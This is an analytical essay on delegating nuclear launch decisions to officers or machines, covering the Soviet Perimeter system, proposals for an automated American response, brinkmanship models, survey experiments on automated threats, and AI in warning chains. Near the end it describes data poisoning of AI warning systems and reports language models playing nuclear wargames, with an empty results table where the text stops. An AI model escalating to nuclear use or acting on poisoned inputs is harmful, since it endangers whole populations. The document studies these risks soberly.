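Requiring a second officer to agree to a launch reduces the risk. If the second officer would go along with a wrongful launch one time in ten, the yearly risk from 100 holders of launch authority falls from 1% to 0.1%. Coded locks that stay closed until a crisis also help, because they shorten the time in which officers could misuse their authority. But officers are probably more likely to make a mistake in a crisis than on an ordinary day.

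Having several holders of launch authority also makes retaliation more likely. If ten submarines survive an attack and each captain independently has a 50% chance of being willing to fire, the chance that at least one fires is 99.9%. A state can therefore make some retaliation almost certain even if no captain would obey under all circumstances.

Copies of one computer program fail together when given the same data, because data that causes an error in one copy causes it in all of them. Suppose 100 launchers run the same program on the same data, and each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the data will trigger a wrongful launch. That is a hundredth of the chance for 100 officers, but all 100 launchers would fire at once. Both arrangements average one wrongly fired launcher per century, yet a rival is much more likely to treat 100 missiles as the start of a war than a single missile.

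Adding backup copies does not solve this problem, and neither does requiring a majority of them to agree. Officers can also make the same mistake if they receive the same false report, but one officer may notice something the others missed, as Arkhipov reportedly did on B-59.

### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to make retaliation possible after an attack had killed its leaders. The accounts given by Barrett, Schwartz and Horowitz and Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, differ in some details but suggest the following sequence:

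1. The leaders activate the system in a crisis. In calm periods it is usually off.
2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory by measuring light, radioactivity, ground shocks and air pressure.
3. If they detect one, the system checks whether its communication links to the leadership still work.
4. If the links are dead, the system passes launch authority to a crew in a protected bunker. Field describes a crew of three officers.
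5. If the crew decides to retaliate, it launches command rockets that fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles.

In this version, Perimeter gives officers launch authority in advance, but a machine determines when they receive it. Other sources describe a more automatic system. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes one that would launch all remaining missiles once its sensors detected flashes and radioactivity. *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) cites a book by David Hoffman that calls Perimeter "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership has given the order. The accounts could be partly compatible if "automated" refers to what happens after the bunker crew decides.

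It is also unclear how much of the system the Soviet Union deployed. Barrett reports that some Western analysts thought it was only partly deployed, while others thought deployment went further. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter still existed and was on "combat duty", and in 2018 a former commander said it had been improved. Both had reason to make Russia's ability to retaliate sound reliable, and outsiders can't easily check their claims.

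A secret system cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it, and Barrett suggests that Perimeter was meant mainly to reassure Soviet generals. If they trusted it to retaliate after an attack, they would feel less pressure to strike first or launch on warning. Blair argued that this could make Perimeter less dangerous than launch on warning. It also waits for an explosion, so a false satellite alarm alone could not trigger it.

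Barrett's fault tree for a mistaken launch through Perimeter has four conditions, all of which must hold:

- The system exists and works.
- Russian leaders believe they are in a crisis and activate it.
- It registers false signs of an American nuclear attack.
- The operator allows the launch to proceed.

The false signs would have to include both an apparent nuclear explosion near Moscow and a loss of communications at about the same time. A terrorist bomb or a meteoroid could cause the apparent explosion, and a cyberattack, criminal activity or a technical fault could cut the communications.

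Meteoroids are probably a small part of this risk. Barrett cites an estimate that about eight a year explode worldwide with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT. If they are spread evenly over the Earth, one explodes within 100 kilometres of Moscow about once in 2,000 years. Perimeter would also have to be active at the time, and its communications would have to fail.

A bomb is more dangerous because it could set off the sensors and also cut communications. In one of Barrett's scenarios, leaders have activated Perimeter in a crisis with the United States when terrorists explode a nuclear weapon near Moscow. The officer in the bunker feels the blast and loses contact with headquarters, and his console shows that all the conditions for a launch have been met. Multiplying the chance of an explosion by the usual chance of a communications failure would badly underestimate this risk. An attack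 by a third country could also combine explosions with attacks on communications.

The officer is the last safeguard, but he would have less evidence to help him recognise a mistake than Petrov had in 1983. In Barrett's scenario, a real nuclear explosion has occurred, and the officer cannot tell from his instruments who caused it.

### The proposal for an American system

Lowther and McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI. They thought stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre, could leave the president at most six minutes to decide. Under their proposal, the president would choose responses in advance, and the system would detect an attack, select one of these responses and order the launch. Unlike Perimeter, it would assess incoming weapons itself and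 might order a launch before any had exploded.

They considered three alternatives for the United States: building forces better able to survive a first strike, adopting a policy of pre-emptive attack, or placing missiles near its rivals to press them into arms control talks. They admitted that AI is "no panacea" and that a system cannot learn nuclear war through repeated play, the way a program can learn the board game Go.

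They gave more detail five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. After an election, the president and his advisers would go through possible attack scenarios and choose a response to each. During an attack, the system in manual mode would recommend the response chosen for the most similar scenario, and the president would decide. In a crisis, he could switch the system to automatic mode and warn the enemy that it would retaliate by itself.

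Their best argument is that presidents are badly prepared for the decision. A president does not take part in the regular nuclear exercises and might have to learn the options while being rushed to a bunker. Choosing responses calmly in advance could be better than choosing them in a panic. But a president can do this without giving a machine launch authority.

Lowther and McGiffin say that their design avoids giving AI decision-making authority. The president does choose the responses, but in automatic mode the software decides whether an attack is under way and which of the president's scenarios it matches. A false alarm could make both judgements wrong.

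Critics doubt that the new weapons have shortened warning times as much as the proposal assumes. O'Brien points out that a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary long-range missile over a long distance, which gives the president more time. Russia's Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten only targets near the coast. Stealthy cruise missiles are a better example of the problem because they might arrive without warning. But an automatic system cannot respond to missiles its sensors have not detected, however quickly it processes data.

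False inputs are the most serious problem. The political scientist Michael Horowitz told Field that no country has fired nuclear missiles at another, so developers would have to train the system on simulated attacks. Lowther and McGiffin reply that existing sensors collect plenty of data for narrower tasks, such as recognising the heat of a missile launch. That data may help software detect a missile, but it cannot show what a whole nuclear attack looks like. O'Brien adds that an enemy would try to feed the sensors false data before a war and destroy them once it began.

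Lowther and McGiffin propose requiring several algorithms of different designs to agree, with a person stepping in if they do not. Different designs reduce the risk that all the algorithms share a programming error, but false or ambiguous data could still cause errors in all of them. It is also unclear who would step in if the algorithms disagreed after the president had died.

An automatic system would be an attractive target for sabotage because someone who forged the right inputs could start a war without deceiving a president. Barrett notes that cutting a network off from the internet does not fully protect it. In 2008 a foreign intelligence agency got into classified American military systems through an infected flash drive.

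Once the missiles were in the air, nobody could recall them after discovering the mistake.

Horowitz argues that forces able to survive a first strike, such as submarines, make up for a shorter warning time. Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on them means accepting many American deaths in the first strike. But launching automatically would not stop missiles already in the air, so it could prevent those deaths only by making an attack less likely. It might also prevent later deaths by destroying weapons the enemy had held back.

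The submarine argument is incomplete, because crews that cannot launch without an order still need someone to send it. Surviving successors and better communications would reduce this problem, as would a letter of last resort if the crew had the means to launch. None of these requires a machine to decide within minutes whether to launch.

### An officer compared with a machine

A machine launches whenever its inputs satisfy the rule, while an officer may refuse because he doubts the order or is horrified by it. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a computer doesn't factor in the enormous costs of nuclear use unless someone programs it to. Automation makes retaliation more certain and could make automated threats more useful for coercion, but it removes a safeguard against false information. In the mid-1970s, almost every Soviet command centre disregarded a false alert order that identical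 machines would all have carried out.

An officer can also use evidence that no one thought to include in a rule. Arkhipov reportedly recognised a signal from an American ship while Savitsky was calling for the torpedo. But Savitsky was also a human delegate, and fear and exhaustion had affected his judgement. Human judgement is a better safeguard when officers have time, rest and someone to contradict them.

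Having an officer oversee a machine is less of a safeguard if he trusts it too much. Field describes a study of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Pilots had said they would not act on an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence, but in a simulator they acted on the warning alone. Some then wrongly told the researchers that there had been supporting evidence. An officer in a bunker like Perimeter's could make the same mistake, and so could a president whose AI only gives advice.

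A machine is much faster, but this matters mainly if a state intends to launch before the first warheads arrive.

Officers and programs are harder to compare on predictability. Engineers can run a program through millions of simulated attacks, and a program with fixed rules responds the same way each time it receives the same data. Nobody can test an officer this thoroughly. But simulations cover only situations that someone thought to include, and the designers of the Thule radar did not anticipate that it would pick up echoes from the moon. An officer's response to an unfamiliar situation is also uncertain, but he can ask for more information or wait.

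If a state with submarines at sea delegates launch authority at all, officers are a better choice than a machine. The state does not need a machine's speed, and it can require that a few officers agree and act only after a confirmed nuclear attack. The case for a machine is stronger for a state whose missiles are all in known silos and whose leaders could all die in one strike. But a state this vulnerable may also have few warning sensors, which would make its machine more likely to act on a false alarm.

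## Using the risk of losing control as a threat

Supporters of automated launch usually want a system that retaliates for a nuclear attack. A government could also set one to launch in response to something smaller, such as foreign help for a country it has just invaded, and use the danger to keep its conquest. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call this an offensive use and contrast it with defensive systems such as Perimeter. The offensive use is an extreme form of brinkmanship, which means coercing an opponent by raising a shared risk of war that neither side fully controls.

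### Why a suicidal threat is hard to believe

A state might threaten to launch nuclear weapons at a rival unless it gives in. If the rival could retaliate, carrying out the threat would destroy the state that made it, so the rival has good reason to think the threat is a bluff. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, points out that both sides have this problem. Each can ensure that the other would lose more than it gained in a war, so their arsenals might cancel each other out.

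People believe some threats even though carrying them out would be dangerous. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling remarks that when Churchill promised that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had sat up all night checking whether that was the right policy. Declaring war on Germany over Poland, by contrast, was a policy decision, and a rival can more easily doubt a promise that depends on such a decision. American promises to defend Western Europe had the same weakness. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, French President de Gaulle questioned whether the United States would "trade New York for Paris".

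A threat made to support a conquest is even harder to believe. Compelling a rival to change course is also generally harder than deterring it from acting, partly because the rival would be seen to give in. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, cite the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for more than self-defence. Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, note that studies disagree about whether nuclear weapons have no effect, a limited effect or a substantial effect on how crises end, partly because researchers chose different cases and coded them differently.

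### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, argued that instead of threatening to start a nuclear war, a government can threaten to do something that might lead to one even though neither side wants it. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance".

Schelling compared the two sides to mountaineers tied together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But one of them can move closer to the edge or dance about on loose gravel, and the other may give in before somebody slips. His purest real-life example was a fighter pilot who "buzzes" another aircraft by flying dangerously close to it.

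In the standard account of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's naval blockade worked by creating a chance that somebody would open fire. The danger looked greater after an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace and Soviet troops shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was less willing than Kennedy to keep running the risk.

This use of risk does not fit easily with Schelling's argument about accidental war from the same year, in which he called for forces that would let a leader wait calmly after an accident. The more safely both sides can wait, the less a rival has to fear from someone who deliberately risks accidents.

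### How much risk a state will run

Powell turned brinkmanship into a simple model. In a crisis, the risk of nuclear war rises for as long as neither side backs down, and each side decides how high it will let the risk go. Let *w* be what a state gains by prevailing, *s* what it loses by backing down and *d* what it loses in a nuclear war. If it could be sure of prevailing by running a risk *r*, it would do so as long as

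*w*(1 − *r*) − *d* × *r* ≥ −*s*

The largest risk that satisfies this condition is the state's resolve, *R*:

*R* = (*w* + *s*) / (*w* + *d*)

A state's resolve therefore rises with the stakes and falls as war becomes more terrible. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Challenger | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from prevailing (*w*) | 50 | 20 |
| Loss from backing down (*s*) | 25 | 10 |
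| Loss in a nuclear war (*d*) | 250 | 280 |
| Resolve (*R*) | 75 / 300 = 25% | 30 / 300 = 10% |

Suppose the challenger decides to hold on until the risk reaches 5% and the defender until it reaches 2%. The defender backs down when the risk reaches 2%, unless war has already broken out. The challenger's expected payoff is 0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 250, or 44. The defender's is −(0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 280), or −15.4. The defender would have lost only 10 by giving way at once.

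Powell compares this to an auction in which the highest bidder wins but everyone pays the second-highest bid. The bids are risks of war, and in the example both sides ran a 2% risk. Nobody who expects to lose such an auction should bid, so if both sides know who has more resolve, the less resolved side gives way immediately and there is no crisis. Crises happen when each side thinks it might outlast the other. The defender would gain 14 on average if the challenger were the one to quit at 2%, so it should enter a contest that will end at 2% if it thinks its chance of winning is above about 18%.

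States in the model usually run much less risk than their resolve would allow, because holding on longer adds danger without guaranteeing success. In one of Powell's cases, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less. A state whose own resolve is 10% then runs a risk of only about 1.5%.

A state that overestimates its rival will quit earlier. Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988) had already found that the state with more resolve may not prevail, and may even be less likely to prevail as its resolve increases. Military strength plays almost no part in these models. Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) added a trade-off between the force a state uses and the risk it creates, and found that a challenger uses less force when the defender is likely to have more resolve. *Conflicts That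 Leave Something to Chance*, a more recent model, finds that the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation can require a state to spend more or less on conventional forces, depending on circumstances.

Critics sometimes point out that leaders in real crises have been reluctant to take risks. Powell replies that this follows from his model, in which a state raises the risk only when it finds backing down worse. He cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found that senior American officials in 1962 believed nuclear war could start without either side deliberately choosing it. Trachtenberg also found that they accepted some risk of such a war and used that risk to influence the Soviet Union.

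Trachtenberg also criticises the theory. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5* quotes his observation that the idea of leaders losing control of events rests to an extraordinary degree on one interpretation of July 1914, an interpretation he rejects. The two findings are compatible, because a threat can work if the target believes that events could get out of control, whether or not they could. But if the danger is smaller than leaders think, the success of a past threat is poor evidence of how close it came to causing a war.

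### A leader still has to choose

As Schelling argued, an accident leads to war only if somebody then decides to fight. Pauly and McDermott see this as a problem for brinkmanship, because a nuclear war that would have been suicidal before the accident would normally still be suicidal afterwards. They revise Schelling's cliff metaphor by adding ledges below the edge. A climber who slips lands on a ledge, perhaps injured, and can then decide whether to climb back up or jump.

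Their explanation for why brinkmanship can work anyway is that nobody knows what a frightened, angry or humiliated leader will choose. They identify three sources of risk:

- Accidents include mechanical failures, collisions and misaimed warning shots. Leaders can make them more likely by putting forces on alert, moving them closer to the enemy or leaving weapons unlocked, but they keep the choice of how to respond.
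- A leader may lose self-control and choose war out of panic or rage. Pauly and McDermott also include decisions based on false alarms or a misreading of the enemy's intentions.
- A leader may lack control of others. An officer with authority delegated in advance could fire, or an enemy in a limited war could decide to escalate.

Even a perfectly calm president could order a mistaken launch if two warning systems both falsely indicated an attack, so false alarms are not mainly a problem of self-control.

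The objection is strongest when both sides know they can survive a first strike. If either side fears that the other is about to attack, launching first may seem less bad than waiting, as the formula for a frightened leader showed. Pauly and McDermott give the non-nuclear example of Japan's leaders in 1941, who understood that attacking Pearl Harbor was a tremendous risk but believed it offered their best chance of survival.

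Psychology can also make brinkmanship a less effective way of communicating. Pauly and McDermott report that leaders tend to overestimate their control over events, so they may create more danger than they realise. Leaders also tend to see an adversary as more united and centrally controlled than it is. A target that makes this mistake may respond to an accident as if the adversary's leaders had ordered an attack.

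### Moving the choice to a machine

Pauly and McDermott claim that leaders must still choose, with the one exception of a "preexisting doomsday machine". Schwartz and Horowitz base their argument on this exception. A leader who switches on such a machine no longer has to convince the target that he would choose suicide.

Some writers compare using the risk of losing control as a threat to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Delegating launch authority to officers is a weaker commitment, because an officer could still refuse to fire.

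The leader still makes a choice, but earlier, when he switches the system on. Powell's formula also applies to that decision. If the machine were certain to fire when the target defied the threat, the challenger in the example should switch it on only if it thought the combined chance of defiance or a mistaken launch was below 25%. A leader could rationally accept that risk even though he would never order the launch himself once the target had defied him. So the answer to Pauly and McDermott works in theory, but only for a leader who is confident the target will give in.

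An automated threat also differs from Schelling's original idea, in which the climber on loose gravel creates a risk he cannot control. If a machine has a clear trigger and works properly, the target can avoid the danger by not setting it off. If the machine sometimes fires by mistake, the target is at risk even without triggering it.

### The Estonia experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. The scenario takes place in 2030. The war in Ukraine formally ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a member of NATO. The researchers compared three kinds of threat:

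- An ambiguous threat does not explicitly mention using nuclear weapons.
- In the explicit threat under human control, Putin says that Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against its forces in Estonia.
- The automated threat is the same, except that Russia's artificial intelligence systems will launch the weapon if its early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft.

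Respondents who read either explicit threat were also told that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order. For the automated threat, the agencies confirmed that the system was switched on.

The first study surveyed 800 UK citizens in September 2023. It told some that Putin would make the final decision, and others that a computer would make it "rather than Putin". Schwartz and Horowitz thought this wording might exaggerate the contrast, so they dropped it from the second study, which surveyed about 1,060 citizens in February 2024. In October 2024 they surveyed 117 members of parliament (MPs) using the milder wording. Each citizen read only one threat, but each MP read both the human-controlled and the automated one, in random order.

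The table shows how answers changed when an explicit threat was automated instead of under human control.

| Question | 800 citizens | About 1,060 citizens | 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference, about 39% for both |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
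| Chance of mistaken nuclear use even if NATO does not defy the threat | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20% of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9% of those who read the human-controlled one. But 42% to 47% still supported defying Putin. Both explicit threats were more credible and effective than the ambiguous one.

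The researchers expected an automated threat to provoke more hostility towards Russia and more support for military spending. They found no significant difference from the human-controlled threat, perhaps because any explicit nuclear threat already alarmed people. In an earlier version of the paper, Schwartz and Horowitz reported that the automated threat made the public see Russia as more threatening than the ambiguous one did. It also increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament.

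### How far the results support the theory

The theory predicts that automating a threat makes it more believable and therefore makes people more willing to back down. Only the first study, which used the strongest wording, found both effects. In the second, citizens found the automated threat more believable but were not significantly less willing to defy it. The MPs were less willing to defy it but did not find it more believable.

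Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations for the MPs' answers. MPs may have given the same best guess for both threats but felt less sure of it when a computer was in charge, and backed down to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that voters would forgive them more easily for giving way to an unprecedented machine than to an ordinary nuclear threat. Both are plausible, but the researchers offered them after seeing the results. Neither supports the original claim that the threat works because people expect the machine to fire.

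The MPs' result is also fragile. A change of nine percentage points among 117 MPs is a net change of about ten people. Its p-value is about 0.02, which is borderline given that the researchers tested three outcomes. MPs who read the two threats together may also have felt they should give different answers. A review of 162 paired experiments, cited by Schwartz and Horowitz, found that political elites generally respond to such changes as the public does, but here the MPs differed from the first group of citizens on two of the three questions.

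In the first study, automation increased the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO defied the threat and by about 13 points if it did not, so the extra danger from defying Putin hardly changed. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of a mistaken launch may encourage a target to back down. That makes sense if backing down would get the system switched off. But if Russia kept it on to protect its troops in Estonia, NATO would face much of the same danger after giving in.

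The wording may explain part of this. The human-controlled threat covered strikes on Russian forces in Estonia, while the automated system would react to any detected missile launch or deployment of strike aircraft. Aircraft deploy for many reasons, so a reader could have judged the automated threat more accident-prone simply because its trigger was broader. The revised wording in the second study did not remove this difference.

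Estonia is a hard test in some ways, because the UK has promised to defend it and has its own nuclear weapons. It is an easy test in other ways, because Russia has already built a partly automated system and has shown it will accept enormous losses. The respondents also had no allies to consult and could not negotiate with Moscow. The experiments give some reason to worry that automation would make nuclear threats more effective, but they do not show how a government would respond to one.

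### When both sides automate

Giving up control, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws out the steering wheel, works as a threat only if the other side can still back down. In the experiments, only Russia automated its launch decision, so humans in the opposing government could still choose to back down. If both sides automated their decisions, the result would depend on what triggered each system.

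Two systems that fire only after a nuclear attack on their own country could coexist as long as neither fired by mistake. But if two governments used automated systems offensively, their demands might be incompatible. For example, one system might launch if NATO aircraft approached Estonia, and the other if Russian troops were still in Estonia on Friday. Neither government could then avoid war by giving way unless it also switched off its own system. Each would therefore want to commit first and announce it, which would encourage both to rush an untested system into service.

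Automating both sides would also remove the chance for a human leader to hold back after a mistaken launch. Suppose each automated system has a 1% chance of firing by mistake during a crisis, and a human leader would retaliate after half of such mistakes. If only one side has automated, the chance of a nuclear exchange from this cause is 0.5%. If both have, a mistaken launch by either system triggers a launch by the other, and the chance rises to about 2% (1 − 0.99²).

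This calculation leaves out the possibility that one system's precautions set off the other. If a Russian alert caused NATO aircraft to take off automatically, and Russian missiles launched when they detected the aircraft, a minor incident could turn into a nuclear war within minutes. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. The market recovered, but a bombed city could not recover in the same way.

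More danger would not necessarily give either side an advantage. Powell cites a result by the economist Barry Nalebuff that if the risk in a crisis rises faster, both sides back down sooner, and the total risk they run stays the same. This result assumes that both sides are still able to back down.

### Secret and unverifiable systems

In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will automatically destroy the world if anyone attacks the country, but has not yet told anyone. Field quotes the American science adviser's complaint that "the whole point of the Doomsday Machine is lost" if it is a secret.

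How much a system deters depends on whether the target believes that it is on. Let *c* be the chance the target gives to this, *m* the chance of a launch if the machine decides and *h* the chance if a human decides:

perceived chance of a launch = *c* × *m* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

Suppose *m* is 90% and *h* is 10%. If the system is completely secret, *c* is zero, and the target thinks defying the threat carries a 10% risk when the true risk is 90%.

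Even a claim that the target doubts can affect its decision. If the target gives the claim a 20% chance of being true, the perceived risk rises from 10% to 26%. A target that would tolerate a risk of 20% would back down once it thought the claim had more than a 12.5% chance of being true. Schwartz and Horowitz argue similarly, without using numbers, that the target needs to see only some chance that the system is on. They add that a government might deliberately stay vague, to gain some of the benefit with less danger to its reputation.

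A government would be tempted to bluff by announcing an automated launch system but secretly keeping an override, since this could win the same concessions as a fully automated one without the danger. Its rivals would know this and discount the announcement, especially if the stakes seemed too low to justify such a risk.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could make its claim more convincing by demonstrating the system, by announcing it publicly so that its leader would lose face by backing down, or by telling the target privately. None of these would prove the claim. The other driver can see a steering wheel fly out of a car, but a successful test shows only that the software works, not that it remains connected to the missiles. A government that let foreign inspectors study the code would help an enemy learn how to deceive the system, and could still add an override after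 they left.

A visible override would make the system safer but weaken the threat, because the target could again hope that the leader would stop the launch. In all three experiments, the intelligence agencies had removed any doubt about whether the system was on, so the results probably show the threat at its most persuasive. Schwartz and Horowitz leave the effect of uncertainty to future research.

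## AI in warning and advice, with a human making the decision

A government can leave the launch decision to a human and still use AI to inform it. A president with ten minutes to decide cannot study radar tracks himself, so he depends on officers to interpret them, and those officers depend partly on software.

That software may be rule-based or use machine learning. A rule-based program follows instructions that engineers wrote, for example to raise an alarm if a heat source climbs at a certain rate. A machine-learning program learns patterns from a large set of examples. A large language model is a machine-learning program trained on vast amounts of text, and it can summarise reports or draft a list of options. Engineers can usually work out why a rule-based program raised an alarm, but this is much harder with machine learning.

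### Uses in service and uses still expected

In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Mishra and Reiner (2025) describe the AI in nuclear systems as narrow, meaning that each program does one defined task. Rule-based programs use satellite and radar data to identify a missile launch and its course, and operators check the result. Other programs look for signs that equipment is about to fail. NORAD's Pathfinder system merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. NORAD previously kept this data in separate systems.

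US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, told Congress in 2025 that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human in the loop. It described "opportunities" to bring AI into the nuclear systems, which suggests that it was still planning this work.

Armed forces already use AI in conventional war for tasks that would also arise in a nuclear crisis. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe one such system, the American Maven Smart System, in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). Using Maven, 20 people in an army corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. In the recent war against Iran, it reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. These examples show that commanders want such tools, but not that anyone uses Maven to assess a nuclear attack.

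Language models are further from documented nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) write in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that these models are entering national-security work, and warn that they "may still shape" the assessments that reach nuclear decision-makers.

| Task | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Detecting a launch | In use, with rule-based programs and human checks |
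| Merging sensor data | In use at NORAD |
| Predicting equipment failures | In use |
| Analysing intelligence | In use in conventional war, with an unclear role in nuclear warning |
| Judging whether an attack is real | Expected, as advice to officers |
| Drafting options for a president | Speculative, though conventional planners have similar tools |
| Rerouting orders around broken links | Speculative |
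| Defending networks against intruders | Plausible, with few public details |

Most of this evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, and secret programmes may have gone further. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that AI could improve cybersecurity, but that an adversary could also use it to threaten command and control.

### One alert, from satellite to president

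Suppose that a nuclear state has installed AI at every stage of warning and advice, and that a crisis with a rival is in its second week. The rival has not attacked. One night the following happens:

1. In the first minute, sunlight on high clouds produces six bright spots over the ocean. A machine-learning program has learned from recordings of many test launches, but its designers had to simulate nuclear attacks because they had no recordings of a real one. It labels the spots as missiles, with 97% confidence.
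2. In the third minute, a radar picks up a faint track from a piece of space debris. An operator would normally dismiss it. The program that merges the data already has the satellite alarm, so it matches the track to one of the six missiles, and the display shows two sensors in agreement.
3. In the fifth minute, a language model summarises the intelligence. The rival's bombers have moved to new bases, perhaps as a precaution. Because the missile alarm is among the model's inputs, its summary describes the move as preparation for war. It also cites an intercepted order that a third party forged.
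4. In the seventh minute, the duty officer sees satellites, radar and intelligence all pointing to an attack. The system has been right in every exercise he can remember. He can ask for an explanation, but it would come from the same software, and he has no time to go through the raw data. He reports high confidence.
5. In the ninth minute, the president sees three possible strikes, ranked, beside a clock. Waiting is not among them because the planners asked the software only for ways to respond to an attack. His defence secretary consults the same software and agrees with its first choice.

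The president kept his authority throughout, and no machine could have launched anything. But nobody in the warning chain looked at evidence that software had not already interpreted. According to Bruce Blair, NORAD once treated agreement between any two of its three sources (satellites, radars and intelligence) as enough for high confidence. In this example, all three agreed because the second and third relied on the first.

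This dependence makes it much more likely that all three checks will be wrong together. Suppose each check misreads a harmless event one time in 100. If their errors are independent, all three will misread the same event once in a million times, but if the second and third simply follow the first, all three will be wrong about once in 100 times. Buying the programs from different companies would only partly help if the companies trained them on the same simulated attacks.

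One remedy is to have a reviewer see the raw sensor data but not the software's conclusion. In June 1980, direct sensor data gave American officers good reason to reject the false numbers on their displays.

Testing cannot remove the problem either. Nobody can test a program on thousands of real attacks, and even if it makes no mistakes on 10,000 harmless events, its true error rate on such events could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, and with as many routine conferences as American operators held in 1979, the program would produce a false alarm about every two years.

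An enemy could also corrupt the inputs through data poisoning, which means planting false or misleading material in the data that an AI system learns from or consults. Shaw and colleagues report a concern among their advisers that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient" if technology makes that person's information unreliable. They also warn of deskilling, in which people who rely heavily on AI lose the ability to do the work themselves. An officer who has spent years approving a program's conclusions might not be able to read a radar track in a crisis.

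### Evidence on automation bias

In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. Faults in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system that tells friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles were partly to blame. The automated decision aid made an error, and the established practice was to rely on the automatic settings. The crews had little time to object, and a nuclear duty officer would have little time too. But two accidents cannot show how often people defer to a machine, or how many correct warnings the crews would have rejected if they had trusted it less.

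Horowitz and Kahn tested this on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, they had ten timed rounds, each with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly or fully obscured aircraft. All but a control group then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in training.

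Participants who received advice changed their answer 23% of the time. If half of the advice was wrong, it would have contradicted their first answer in about half of the rounds, so they would have changed their answer in nearly half of the disagreements. They followed a well-tested human slightly more often than a well-tested algorithm, but when the adviser was still in training, they followed the algorithm more often than the human.

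Participants with moderate familiarity with AI were the most likely to switch after advice from an algorithm. Their estimated chance of switching was 29%, compared with 19% for the least familiar participants and 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while people who know more see its limits.

The experiment shows that people often defer to a machine on a hard task, but the switching rate alone does not show that they defer too much, which would be automation bias. Someone who switches to the right answer has used the advice well, and the participants had good reason to accept help. In the practice rounds they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing.

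Military training may reduce automation bias. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were less prone to the bias. The researchers think the academy's training in AI and in high-stakes decisions probably contributed, but they could not prove it. The public took the test about two years earlier, before many people had much experience of AI, and this gap could explain some of the difference. The stakes were also low, since the cadets were identifying imaginary aircraft for a small amount of course credit.

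A review of earlier research, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more errors of automation bias when a machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is worrying for nuclear warning because a warning system would ideally be right for decades, which would give its operators reason to stop checking it.

### Language models in simulated crises

If a language model drafted options for a president, its tendencies would matter as well as its accuracy. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

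In each turn of the simulation, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither side saw the other's choice before making its own. A nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more violent than the model had chosen, and only the side that took the action learned that this was an accident.

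| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
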